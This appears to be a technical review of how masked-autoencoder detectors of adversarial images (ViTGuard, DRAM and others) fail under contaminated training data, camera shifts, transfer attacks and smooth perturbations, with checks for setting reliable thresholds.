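SAEgis raised far more false alarms than intended when the kind of image changed. A detector based on a masked autoencoder can fail in the same way, because its model and threshold are both fitted to clean images. It works only if there are enough clean images, the training set contains no attacked ones, later images resemble the training set, and the model reconstructs attacked images less accurately than clean ones.

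### Attacks among the training images

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker does not interfere with training, and Karami and colleagues also consider only attacks on finished models. Neither group's main experiments include contaminated training data, so any estimate of the harm from contamination has to come from work on other anomaly detectors.

Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe contaminated training data as a mixture,

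$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{normal}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{anomalous}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination ratio. A model fitted to this mixture treats anomalies as a rare kind of normal image. In 57 image and text datasets from a standard benchmark, the median share of anomalies was 5%. Those are ordinary anomalies, and attacks are presumably much rarer in a collection of photographs. But an operator who keeps retraining on recent inputs will include the attacks that the detector missed. If a tenth of the inputs were attacked and the detector caught 60% of those at an FPR of 1%, about 4% of the images it let through would be attacks.

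If the training data contains attacked images, an ordinary autoencoder can learn to copy them. A masked autoencoder cannot copy hidden patches, but it can lower its training loss by learning to continue a perturbation from the visible patches into the hidden ones, or to keep the visible perturbation from disturbing the rest of its prediction. Both changes lower the reconstruction error on later attacked images.

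A simple linear model, which does not come from the cited papers, shows how few attacked images this might take. Suppose an attack adds one fixed pattern, with strength $A$ and a random sign, to both the visible and the hidden patches in a share $\varepsilon$ of the training images. Natural images also vary along this pattern, with variance $s^2$, but independently in the two sets of patches. The best linear predictor then reproduces a share

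$$b = \frac{\varepsilon A^2}{s^2 + \varepsilon A^2}$$

of the pattern in the hidden patches. The rise in squared error along the pattern shrinks to $(1-b)^2$ of its original size.

| Share of training images attacked | Rise that remains if $s = A/10$ | Rise that remains if $s = A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 25% | 98% |
| 5% | 3% | 91% |

Contamination is most harmful when natural images hardly vary along the attack pattern, which is also when the attack would otherwise be easiest to detect. In the model, every attack uses the same pattern, which is the worst case. If perturbations differ from image to image and their visible patches are little help in predicting the hidden ones, the autoencoder has much less to learn from them.

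#### Measured losses

In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how contaminated training data affects two image detectors, neither of which reconstructs images. MHRot predicts how an image has been rotated or shifted. NTL learns several ways to transform an image's features so that each result stays close to the original but differs from the others, and it scores how badly a new image fits this pattern. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), they treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous. They also used MVTec AD, which contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects.

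The table gives AUCs after training on clean data, training on contaminated data as if it were clean, and training with the paper's remedy, latent outlier exposure (LOE).

| Detector and data | Contamination | Clean training | Contaminated training | Contaminated, with LOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.957 | 0.913 | 0.949 |
| NTL, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.947 | 0.850 | 0.929 |
| MHRot, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.864 |
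| MHRot, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.937 | 0.888 | 0.914 |
| NTL, MVTec AD | 10% | 0.974 | 0.942 | 0.959 |
| NTL, MVTec AD | 20% | 0.974 | 0.894 | 0.929 |

On Fashion-MNIST, contamination nearly triples the share of pairs that NTL ranks in the wrong order, from 5.3% to 15%.

LOE alternates between two steps. It ranks the training images by their current anomaly scores and labels a fixed share at the top as anomalies. It then updates the model to lower the usual loss on the remaining images and an opposite loss on the labelled ones. The user has to guess the share, but on CIFAR-10 a guess off by five percentage points lowered AUC by at most 1.4 points.

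This remedy would probably help less against adversarial images, because it needs a score that already ranks most contaminants near the top. In ViTGuard's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, pixel error had an AUC of only 0.6267 for CW. If 10% of a training set were CW images, and the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, removing the 10% with the highest pixel error would eliminate only about a fifth of the attacks, and four fifths of the discarded images would be clean. If the training images have reliable labels, a more direct method is to run the target classifier on them and set aside those it misclassifies. This should catch successful attacks on that classifier, but it would also remove some difficult clean images.

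*ContraLog* (2026) comes closer to masked reconstruction. Its detector trains only on normal computer log sequences, learning to predict hidden parts of them. When the researchers relabelled some abnormal sequences as normal, results worsened moderately up to 2% contamination and more sharply from 3%, with an F1 score of 62.12% at 5%. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to the whole training set or to the share of abnormal sequences that were relabelled. If they refer to the latter, much less contamination caused the same decline.

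The effect of contaminated training data also depends on the type of detector. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on sensor records from a water treatment testbed, adding attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the normal ones. Detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours degraded most, which makes sense because a single attack record in the training set gives every similar attack a close neighbour. Two autoencoders fell in the middle, and principal component analysis (PCA), which fits a flat subspace to the data, stayed relatively stable. A detector's results after clean training did not predict how well it would withstand contamination.

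These experiments insert existing anomalies, whereas a deliberate poisoner could design images to do as much damage as possible. Ozbek and colleagues note this difference and cite earlier work in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors. PCA's stability in their tests therefore doesn't show that it would withstand deliberate poisoning.

#### A threshold set on contaminated data

Contamination can also spoil the threshold even when the model is sound. Suppose a detector separates attacked from clean images perfectly, and an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of held-out images score above it. If 5% of those images are unnoticed attacks, the threshold falls within the range of attack scores, and the detector later catches only a fifth of similar attacks. In general, if separation is perfect and the contamination ratio $\varepsilon$ exceeds the target FPR $F$, the TPR is $F/\varepsilon$.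 The detector appears to perform well because the operator sees almost no false alarms.

Ozbek and colleagues avoided this effect by setting thresholds on separate data they had labelled and left unaltered. They note that their results may therefore underestimate failures in practice, where the same faulty records can be in both the training and calibration data.

### Clean images of an unfamiliar kind

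A high reconstruction error shows that the model predicted an image badly, but not why. Researchers also use the same kinds of score to find new objects and physical defects. DRAM's closest competitor detected attacks using the loss of a network that predicts rotation. MHRot uses a similar loss, and in experiments by Qiu and colleagues it separated unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-10 from the familiar one with an AUC of 0.882.

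Reconstruction itself can work even better as a test for novelty. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.992 on MVTec AD for DeCo-Diff, a diffusion model that repairs product photographs and compares the result with the input. The defects were scratches and similar faults in the products, and the photographs were not adversarial. A detector of adversarial images that used this score would therefore flag an ordinary photograph of a scratched table as an attack.

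Karami and colleagues describe the highest reconstruction errors as typical of abnormal or out-of-distribution inputs, which include much more than attacks. A clean scan from an unusual machine could therefore be sent for purification. They also warn that a uniform defence may be unfair to hospitals with unusual data, yet they train one autoencoder per dataset rather than one per hospital.

#### When the camera changes

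Noise, blur and compression change the reconstruction error in different ways. Independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in the hidden patches adds $s^2$ to the expected squared error per value, because the model cannot predict it. For $s = 0.03$, or about eight brightness levels out of 255, the increase is 0.0009. An attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 adds at most about 0.001 through the hidden patches, so ordinary sensor noise can have almost the same effect. Blur usually lowers the error by removing texture that the model would have failed to predict. Compression also removes fine detail but can introduce artificial edges, so it could raise or lower the error.

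Suppose clean images from one camera have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.0003, and an attack raises every error by 0.0008. The operator sets the threshold for an FPR of 1%. The table shows what happens if the operator keeps that threshold for another camera. The calculation ignores any effect of noise or blur on the prediction.

| Camera | Change in clean error | FPR | TPR |
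|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 0 | 1% | 63% |
| Noisier, $s = 0.02$ | +0.0004 | 16% | 95% |
| Noisier, $s = 0.03$ | +0.0009 | 75% | Over 99% |
| Softer lens | −0.0005 | Under 0.01% | 9% |

In a test that included only attacked images, the noisier cameras would appear to improve the detector. The AUC would not reveal the problem either, because it stays at 0.97 for each camera when clean and attacked errors shift by the same amount. The softer lens causes the most dangerous failure, because the detector raises few alarms and misses nine attacks in ten.

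Setting a separate threshold for each camera would restore the original rates in this example. That requires knowing which camera took each picture, but someone who uploads an image to a public service can remove or falsify that information. A single threshold for all cameras has to accommodate the noisiest one, so the detector is more likely to miss attacks on images from the others.

Changes in subject matter affect reconstruction error less predictably than added noise does. Clean pictures of dense foliage may have high errors if the model trained mostly on portraits, while cartoons with large flat areas may have lower errors than any photograph. Unfamiliar subjects can also affect ViTGuard's distances. If the autoencoder fills in part of an unfamiliar object with something else, the classifier can respond differently to the reconstruction even though nobody attacked the image.

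### Images that the model reconstructs too well

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder trained only on normal data can reconstruct some anomalies perfectly. Their proof begins with linear models. If every normal record consists of two equal numbers between 0 and 1, a linear autoencoder with one hidden value can store their average and output it twice, so it reconstructs every normal record exactly. It also exactly reconstructs (100, 100), which lies far outside the training data. The same happens with more dimensions, because a linear autoencoder learns a flat subspace that extends without limit beyond the data.

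Bouman and Heskes found a similar failure in experiments with nonlinear autoencoders. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number hidden representation on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They then searched the plane of possible representations, decoded each point into an image and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed it. One image resembled none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. (These must be sums over pixels, since the mean squared error for values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.) With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the training images had errors of at least 1.61.

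The failure appeared in only some runs, depending on the digits and the random starting weights. In some cases, a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A detector can therefore do well on a test set and still have such regions.

#### What masking changes

Hiding patches prevents direct copying but not this kind of extrapolation. In the example with two equal numbers, a masked model learns to predict either number from the other, so it fills in (100, 100) without error whichever number is hidden. More generally, if clean images lay exactly on a flat subspace and the visible patches determined the rest, a linear masked model would reproduce every point on the subspace, however distant. Similarly, with real images, a masked autoencoder can probably fill in the hidden patches of a uniform magenta square almost perfectly, even if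 no training photograph looks like it.

The search by Bouman and Heskes is harder to apply to a standard masked autoencoder. The model represents the visible part of an image by dozens of long vectors, which can't be searched on a two-dimensional grid. Their examples are also far from the training data, whereas adversarial images with small perturbations lie close to clean ones. Their results disprove the claim that every anomaly has a high reconstruction error, but they do not show how often adversarial images have a low one.

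#### How much of an anomaly survives

Zhang measures how much of an anomaly remains after a diffusion model has repaired the image, a quantity called the leak. DeCo-Diff starts from the test image and repairs it in several steps. At each step the network predicts a clean image, and the procedure moves part of the way towards it. If $a_k$ is the strength of the anomaly before a step and $\ell_k$ its strength in the prediction, then

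$$a_{k+1} = \rho_k a_k + (1-\rho_k)\ell_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the step schedule. With $\rho_k = 0.7$, for example, 70% of the anomaly remains in the next state even if the network removes it completely from its prediction.

Zhang pasted 395 artificial anomalies onto clean MVTec AD photographs. The median leak, the share of an anomaly that remained after repair, was 34% with one step and 58% with five. For 1,220 real defects, it was 59% and 79%. More steps made the repair worse mainly because the network then received its own partly repaired images, which differ from those in its training. DeCo-Diff still detected defective products with an AUC of 0.992, perhaps because a fifth of a visible scratch is enough to detect it. A perturbation of a few brightness levels would be much harder to detect after such a loss.

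The formula does not apply to a masked autoencoder, which fills in the hidden patches in one pass and never receives their contents. An analogous quantity would be the share of the hidden perturbation that the model reproduces from the visible patches,

$$\ell = \frac{d_M \cdot J d_V}{\|d_M\|_2^2},$$

with $d_M$ the perturbation on the hidden patches and $J d_V$ the change in their prediction. It is close to 1 if an attacker brightens the whole image evenly, and 0 if the visible patches reveal nothing about the hidden perturbation. Researchers who have both the clean and the attacked version of an image could measure it by reconstructing both with the same mask and comparing the results.

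Zhang's finding about normal detail is more directly relevant. Running DeCo-Diff's repair for longer preserved more of both the anomalies and the normal texture, while stronger repair removed more of both. Masking is an extreme case, since hiding a piece of wood removes its particular grain along with any scratch. Zhang tested something similar by supplying the true outline of the defect and regenerating that area from heavy noise. Pixel average precision, which is high when defective pixels rank above normal ones, rose on average by only 1.8 points from 76.8, with a gain of 20.1 points for transistors and a loss of 9.7 for bottles. When the system had to estimate the area itself, the score was at best 72.7, lower than without regeneration.

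Masking helps most where the surroundings determine what a clean hidden patch should contain, and how well they do so varies with the subject of the image. Removing more of an anomaly therefore does not guarantee better detection.

### Enough clean images

Sun and colleagues tested how ViTGuard performs when few clean images are available for a new task. They took an autoencoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 250 epochs (passes through the data) on 10% to 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with ViT-16 as the target classifier. With 10% of the data, the combined detector's TPR at an FPR of 5% was at or near 1 for FGSM, APGD and Patch-Fool. For the other attacks, it rose gradually with more training data.

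CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even the smallest share contains 5,000. The autoencoder had also learned from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs. The experiment shows that a good starting model reduces the need for task-specific data. It doesn't show how well an autoencoder trained from scratch on 5,000 images would do, or whether Tiny-ImageNet would be a useful starting point for brain scans, which look very different from everyday photographs.

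Zhang's measurements suggest that a threshold set on training images can be far too low. For each photograph, Zhang took the 99.9th percentile of DeCo-Diff's pixel scores. This averaged 8.4 on clean training photographs, 22.3 on 362 clean photographs held out of training, and 24.4 on clean test photographs. A pixel threshold based on the training images would be about a third of the appropriate value. The gap was smaller for Dinomaly, which reconstructs features instead of pixels. Its average was 5.4 on training photographs and 7.5 on test photographs.

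A masked autoencoder may memorize less than DeCo-Diff, because training applies a new random mask each time an image is used. But ViTGuard's autoencoder trains for 250 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 500 on Tiny-ImageNet, which gives it many chances to memorize individual images. The gap is easy to measure, so there is no need to assume it is small.

Holding out images to set the threshold leaves fewer for training, which is a particular problem for small institutions. Karami and colleagues use a dataset of 3,000 brain scans and simulate ten hospitals. If the scans were divided equally, each hospital would have 300 for training, calibration and testing combined, so a threshold for a 1% false positive rate would depend on at most three scans.

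### Checks before trusting a threshold

The following checks need no new detection method, and most of them need no attacked images.

1. **Compare training and held-out scores.** If the upper percentiles differ noticeably, the model has memorized some of its training images. Set the threshold on the held-out ones.
2. **Look for contamination in both sets.** Inspect the images with the highest scores and those that the target classifier mislabels. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a cleaning step that does not require the contamination ratio. As the CW example shows, however, a filter can miss subtle attacks, so a record of where the images came from is worth having too.
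3. **Measure the FPR separately for each source.** Test every camera, image format and common subject on its own. With 1,000 clean images and a true FPR of 1%, 18 or more false alarms would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. An overall FPR of 1% can hide a rate of 10% for a source that supplies only a tenth of the images.
4. **Alter clean images in ordinary ways.** Add noise of about five brightness levels, blur the images slightly, and save them at the compression settings that users are likely to choose. Then check both the FPR and, if attacked images are available, the TPR. The second measurement matters because blur can hide attacks without causing a single false alarm.
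5. **Search for strange images with low errors.** Bouman and Heskes suggest using projected gradient descent when a grid search is impractical. For a masked autoencoder, the search can start from random noise and adjust the pixels to lower the mean error over many masks. If it ends in a picture unlike any clean image but with a normal score, the error is not a reliable measure of how unusual an image is.

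The operator should repeat the third check whenever the sources change, and monitor the share of images flagged in use. A sudden rise could come from an attack or a new phone model, and somebody has to look at the flagged images to find out which. A sudden fall should also be investigated, since a batch of blurred images could cause it while making attacks harder to detect.

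## Perturbations spread over the whole image

Even with clean training data and a sound threshold, a detector misses attacks that change its score too little. Published detection rates for whole-image perturbations range from 13% to 100%. The size of the perturbation explains part of this range, but its pattern and the model the attacker used to compute it also matter.

### DRAM's results by attack

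Tsai and colleagues tested DRAM on ImageNet photographs with eight attacks on ResNet-50. The table compares its TPR at an FPR of 0.2 with those of two other detectors. One is the detector based on rotation prediction, and the other adds random noise to the image and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The third column gives the largest mean squared change per colour value that each limit allows, for a 224×224-pixel image with values from 0 to 1.

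| Attack | Limit | Largest mean squared change | DRAM | Rotation loss | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.00025 | 85.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| FGSM | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.00098 | 96.8% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.00098 | 91.3% | 90.3% | 70.2% |
| PGD | L-infinity, 16/255 | 0.0039 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 67.5% |
| BIM | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.00098 | 90.2% | 89.3% | 69.7% |
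| AutoAttack | Not given | – | 82.0% | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| PGD | L2, 1 | 0.0000066 | 59.0% | 55.1% | 35.4% |
| CW | L2, 1 | 0.0000066 | 57.4% | 35.2% | 63.0% |

DRAM misses more than 40% of the attacks with an L2 limit of 1, even though it flags a fifth of clean images. Doubling the L-infinity limit raises its TPR for both FGSM and PGD. Under the L2 limit, its TPRs for PGD and CW are almost equal, although the two attacks search in different ways. Pixel error therefore seems to depend more on the size of a perturbation than on the attack method. FGSM is easier to detect than PGD at the same limit, probably because its single step moves nearly every value by the full 8/255, while PGD can leave many values well inside the limit.

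The AutoAttack result is hard to compare with the others because the paper doesn't state the perturbation limit used. If the limit was 4/255, a common choice for ImageNet, the 82.0% would be close to the FGSM result. If it was 8/255, the result would suggest that AutoAttack's perturbations are harder to detect than PGD's at the same limit.

The added-noise method did better than DRAM on CW, at 63.0% against 57.4%, although Tsai and colleagues describe DRAM as the best detector on all eight attacks. A CW image may only just receive its wrong label, so a little noise can change the classifier's output again. Measuring the classifier's response detects this change even when the pixel error is nearly normal.

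### ViTGuard at a strict false positive rate

Sun and colleagues report the following TPRs for ViTGuard's combined detector at an FPR of 1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ViT-16 | CIFAR-10, ViT-32 | CIFAR-100, ViT-16 | CIFAR-100, ViT-32 | Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PGD | 95.6% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
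| APGD | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| CW | 83.0% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| SGM | 87.0% | 74.0% | 92.5% | 65.4% | 43.2% | 12.9% |
| SE | 100.0% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 71.9% | 83.6% | 44.0% |
| TR | 99.9% | 90.3% | 96.8% | 83.5% | 88.2% | 50.7% |

ViTGuard caught at least 83% of images from the four attacks computed on the target classifier. Its weak results were all for transfer attacks, especially on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-32, where the worst case was SGM, computed on a small ResNet. With ViT-16, the detector caught 99.9% of PGD images but only 43.2% of SGM images. Both attacks had the same L-infinity limit, step size and number of steps, so the limit cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that SGM changes images in directions that another network is sensitive to, so the images can be misclassified without changing ViT-16's internal state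 as much.

The CW result may be somewhat optimistic. Sun and colleagues set CW's confidence parameter to 50, which tends to produce larger changes than the attack needs. A lower setting would leave less to detect in the pixels. Its effect on ViTGuard's distances is less clear, because replacing half of such an image might easily restore the correct label.

#### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. For SGM on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-16, where the CLS distance had an AUC of 0.9627, the combined detector's TPR was 86.8% at an FPR of 5%, 44 percentage points higher than at an FPR of 1%. With ViT-32, the better distance had an AUC of 0.9022, but the combined detector's TPR was only 12.9% at an FPR of 1% and 46.2% at 5%.

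If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.9022 would correspond to a TPR of about 31% at an FPR of 1%. The combined detector splits its false alarms between two distances, but even a threshold set for an FPR of 0.5% would give a TPR of about 23%. The observed TPR of 12.9% suggests that a few clean images have unusually large distances, which raise the thresholds. The autoencoder may reconstruct these images badly.

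#### Attacks that get past both models

TPR covers only successful attacks, so a transfer attack that often fails may do little harm even if the detector misses it. The clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack is a lower bound on the share of test images for which the attack succeeded. Multiplying this by the share of successful attacks that ViTGuard misses gives an estimate of the share of test images that get past both the classifier and the detector. The table gives this estimate for Tiny-ImageNet at an FPR of 1%.

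| Attack | ViT-16: fools classifier | ViT-16: also escapes detection | ViT-32: fools classifier | ViT-32: also escapes detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.0% | 0.1% | 84.7% | 0.1% |
| CW | 85.0% | 11.3% | 84.5% | 8.7% |
| SGM | 50.8% | 28.9% | 47.1% | 41.0% |
| SE | 33.4% | 5.5% | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| TR | 62.3% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 15.6% |

SGM is the most effective attack on the protected system, although it needs no access to the target classifier. PGD fools the classifier on almost every image but rarely escapes detection. An attacker who ignores the detector can therefore do better with a substitute model than with the target classifier's weights.

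ViTGuard's lower rates on ViT-32 may partly reflect a mismatch in patch size. The masked autoencoder hides 16-pixel patches, so each 32-pixel patch of ViT-32 covers four of them. With half the image hidden at random, all four are hidden for only about 6% of ViT-32 patches. Most of the others contain both original and reconstructed pixels, so part of the perturbation remains. But PGD detection on ViT-32 is still nearly perfect on Tiny-ImageNet, so the mismatch can matter only for weaker signals.

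### How much does size explain?

The error on hidden patches rises partly with the square of the perturbation, as the earlier derivation showed, so large changes should be easier to detect. When Sun and colleagues used pixel error alone on Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC was 0.8994 for PGD and 0.6267 for CW. PGD could change each value by up to 0.06, for a mean square of at most 0.0036. CW's perturbations had an L2 size of 2.46. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image, this gives a mean square of

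$$\frac{2.46^2}{150{,}528} \approx 0.00004,$$

about 90 times less than PGD's maximum.

The paper does not state the pixel scale, but the ratio is the same as long as both numbers use the same scale. The ratio does depend on the image size, and would be only about 7 if the L2 size referred to the original 64-pixel images. This seems unlikely, because the adversarial patch attacks in the same experiments alter 16-pixel patches of the enlarged images.

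Under the assumption of normal scores with equal spread, the AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The two AUCs correspond to separations of about 1.8 for PGD and 0.46 for CW, a ratio of only 4.

Both tests used clean images from the same dataset, so the spread of clean scores should be about the same. If the rise in error equalled the mean squared perturbation, the spread would be 0.0020 based on the PGD result and 0.00009 based on the CW result, which cannot both be right. If the spread is 0.0020, CW must raise the error by about 0.0009, or 23 times its mean squared perturbation. If the spread is 0.00009, PGD must raise the error by less than 5% of its maximum mean squared perturbation.

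#### Why the separations differ so little

One likely reason is that PGD's perturbations were much smaller than the limit allowed. The attack took ten steps of 0.006, so without a random start, the perturbation of a pixel value reaches 0.06 only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If the directions were independent, the mean square would be 10 × 0.006², or 0.00036, a tenth of the maximum. CW would then have to raise the error by only about twice its own mean square. PGD's actual mean square is probably between 0.00036 and the maximum.

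Results from another detector in the same experiments support this explanation. MSCN uses statistics of neighbouring pixels' contrast-normalised values, without reconstructing the image or using the classifier. It trains on examples of the attack it has to detect. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-16, its AUC was 0.9993 for FGSM, 0.9743 for APGD and 0.7857 for PGD, with the same limit of 0.06. FGSM moves nearly every value to the limit in one step, and APGD begins with steps larger than the limit. PGD's smaller steps probably left a fainter perturbation.

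A CW perturbation may also raise the error by more than its own mean square if it disturbs the prediction of hidden patches. Dou and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much attention changes when an attack shifts the features of a layer. The bound is proportional to the product of this shift and a matrix that depends on the model and the image. This product can be zero for some shifts, so the theorem makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that a CW perturbation changes attention.

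The perturbation may also tend to point in the same direction as the clean residual. The error then contains a term proportional to the perturbation's amplitude rather than its square. A 90-fold difference in mean square is only a 9.5-fold difference in amplitude, so this term would bring the expected ratio much closer to 4.

Finally, the assumption of equal spread may be wrong. If PGD raises the error a lot on some images and very little on others, the attacked scores spread out, which lowers the AUC even when the average rise is large. One way to test the effect of size would be to shrink each PGD perturbation to CW's L2 size and recompute the error. If the AUC for PGD stayed above 0.6267, something other than size would have to explain the remaining difference.

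DRAM's results also depend only weakly on perturbation size. The maximum mean square under PGD's L-infinity limit of 8/255 is about 150 times that under an L2 limit of 1, but the separation only doubles, from about 1.1 under the L2 limit (59.0% TPR) to about 2.2 under the L-infinity limit (91.3% TPR). The conversion from TPR to separation is rough because DRAM uses a statistical test and may judge batches rather than single images.

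Detection depends on the reconstruction model as well as the perturbation. Sun and colleagues computed pixel error with a small convolutional autoencoder modelled on MagNet's. For the same attack and classifier, its AUC on PGD was 0.5096, barely above chance, compared with 0.8994 for the masked autoencoder. On CW it was 0.5014. They attribute this to the small autoencoder's poor reconstruction of clean images, but the model may also copy the perturbation. The comparison cannot separate these causes, since the masked autoencoder is also much larger.

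### The role of frequency

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. With a suitable transform, the squared residual is the sum of its squared components at each frequency:

$$\|r'\|_2^2 = \sum_k |r'_k|^2.$$

A perturbation can therefore be obvious at some frequencies and still barely change the total error. Suppose the clean residual contributes 0.0025 to the mean squared error at coarser frequencies and 0.00005 at the finest ones. A perturbation that adds 0.00004 at the finest frequencies raises their contribution by 80%, but the total error by only 1.6%. DRAM's score gives every frequency the same weight. Dividing each component by its usual size on clean images before adding them up would make the change much easier to detect.

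*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong et al., 2023) found that classifiers built on masked autoencoders (MAE) depend heavily on medium and high frequencies. The paper compared ViT-Base models that were pretrained in different ways and then trained with labels on ImageNet. Like MAE, BEiT and PeCo learn by filling in hidden patches, but they predict a code for each patch's content instead of its pixels. Under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 1/255, the MAE-based classifier kept 1.9% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for BEiT, 13.1% for PeCo and 8.8% for a model trained only with labels. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.6%, which was similar to or better than that of most of the others.

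Removing medium and high frequencies from clean images reduced the MAE-based classifier's accuracy more than the other classifiers'. Huang and colleagues also measured how strongly the classification loss responded to each frequency, and again found the MAE-based model more sensitive to medium and high frequencies. They suggest that predicting raw pixels forces a model to learn fine texture that has little to do with an object's identity.

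They then added learned patterns to the images before classification. Patterns restricted to medium and high frequencies raised accuracy under PGD from 1.9% to 69.3%, while patterns without high frequencies raised it only to 2.6%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy with the medium- and high-frequency patterns was only 15.9%, so the PGD result overstates the gain in robustness. The difference between the patterns still suggests that the frequency range matters.

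This sensitivity could help a detector if the perturbation disturbs the predictions and raises the reconstruction error. But in fine texture, the error on clean images may already be large enough to hide the increase. Huang and colleagues tested classifiers after further training and did not measure reconstruction error, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

#### Enlarged photographs

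ViTGuard's enlarged test images lack fine detail, which probably makes perturbations easier to detect. A 32-pixel CIFAR photograph enlarged to 224 pixels can contain original detail in only (32/224)², or 2%, of the available frequency range. For a 64-pixel Tiny-ImageNet photograph, the figure is 8%, so perturbations should stand out more on CIFAR.

MSCN's results fit this account. Its AUC for PGD with ViT-16 was 0.9763 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7857 on Tiny-ImageNet, although the L-infinity limit was twice as large on Tiny-ImageNet. For SGM, the AUC fell from 0.9980 to 0.8288. ViTGuard's TPR for SGM also fell, from 87.0% to 43.2%, though the datasets differ in other ways and the detector used a different layer for each dataset. DRAM's tests used full-resolution photographs, but their results can't be compared directly with these because the score and target classifier were different.

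### Smooth, coloured, warped and generated images

The DRAM, ViTGuard and MedFedPure papers do not test smooth, colour, geometric or generated attacks. The threat model of Karami and colleagues covers only L-infinity perturbations. Predictions about other perturbations are therefore inferred from how masked reconstruction works.

#### Gradual changes

A simple predictor shows how smoothness can hide a perturbation. Suppose it estimates each hidden pixel by averaging the pixels 16 places to its left and right, and an attacker adds a horizontal wave with wavelength $\lambda$ pixels. The predictor reproduces a share $\cos(32\pi/\lambda)$ of the wave in the hidden pixel. The share of the wave's mean square that remains in the residual is

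$$\left(1-\cos\frac{32\pi}{\lambda}\right)^2.$$

| Wavelength | Share of mean square left in the residual |
|---|---|
| 448 pixels | 0.06% |
| 224 pixels | 1% |
| 112 pixels | 14% |
| 64 pixels | 100% |
| 32 pixels | 400% |

At a wavelength of 32 pixels, the predictor gets the wave's sign wrong, which quadruples the wave's contribution to the error. At 224 pixels, the wave's contribution falls by 99%. A trained masked autoencoder can use many more visible patches, so it might reproduce waves that this predictor gets wrong. However, an attacker limited to smooth patterns has fewer options and may need a much larger change to produce a wrong label.

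#### Colour and brightness

If an attacker brightens a whole image by 20 levels out of 255, the change far exceeds the common L-infinity limit and has an L2 size of about 30. But if the autoencoder reproduces 98% of the change from the visible patches, the remaining 2% adds only about 0.0000025 to the mean squared error, one sixteenth of the CW perturbation's mean square. A colour tint would also add little to the error if it shows in the visible patches.

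ViTGuard could also miss changes in overall brightness or tint, because its reconstruction would keep them. The classifier could then make the same mistake on the altered image and the reconstruction, with little difference in its attention or CLS state. However, an attacker who can change only brightness and tint has few ways to produce a wrong label, and a classifier trained on varied lighting may withstand most of them.

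#### Rotation and warping

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixel values by large amounts, but the result still has ordinary edges and textures, so there is no obvious reason why the autoencoder would reconstruct it badly. Rotation also requires resampling, which usually blurs fine detail. Like the blur from a softer lens, this blur may lower the reconstruction error and help the attack stay below the threshold.

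#### Generated images and unfamiliar perturbations

An attacker can also use a generative model to create or edit an image that looks natural but receives the wrong label. The reconstruction error may be normal or even low if the generator has learned the same regularities as the masked autoencoder, but it could rise if the generator leaves visible artefacts. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* provides only indirect evidence, because its generated perturbations changed a network's features rather than an image's pixels.

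Perturbations computed on substitute models trained to resist attacks often follow the shapes in an image more closely than those computed on ordinary models. Gao and colleagues found them harder to detect on CIFAR-10. The pixel version of their detector, which trains on attacked images, had an average AUC of 0.918 for attacks computed on the target classifier and 0.889 for attacks from single ordinary substitutes. The average fell to 0.673 for attacks from a substitute trained on adversarial images and to 0.518 for attacks from two such models combined.

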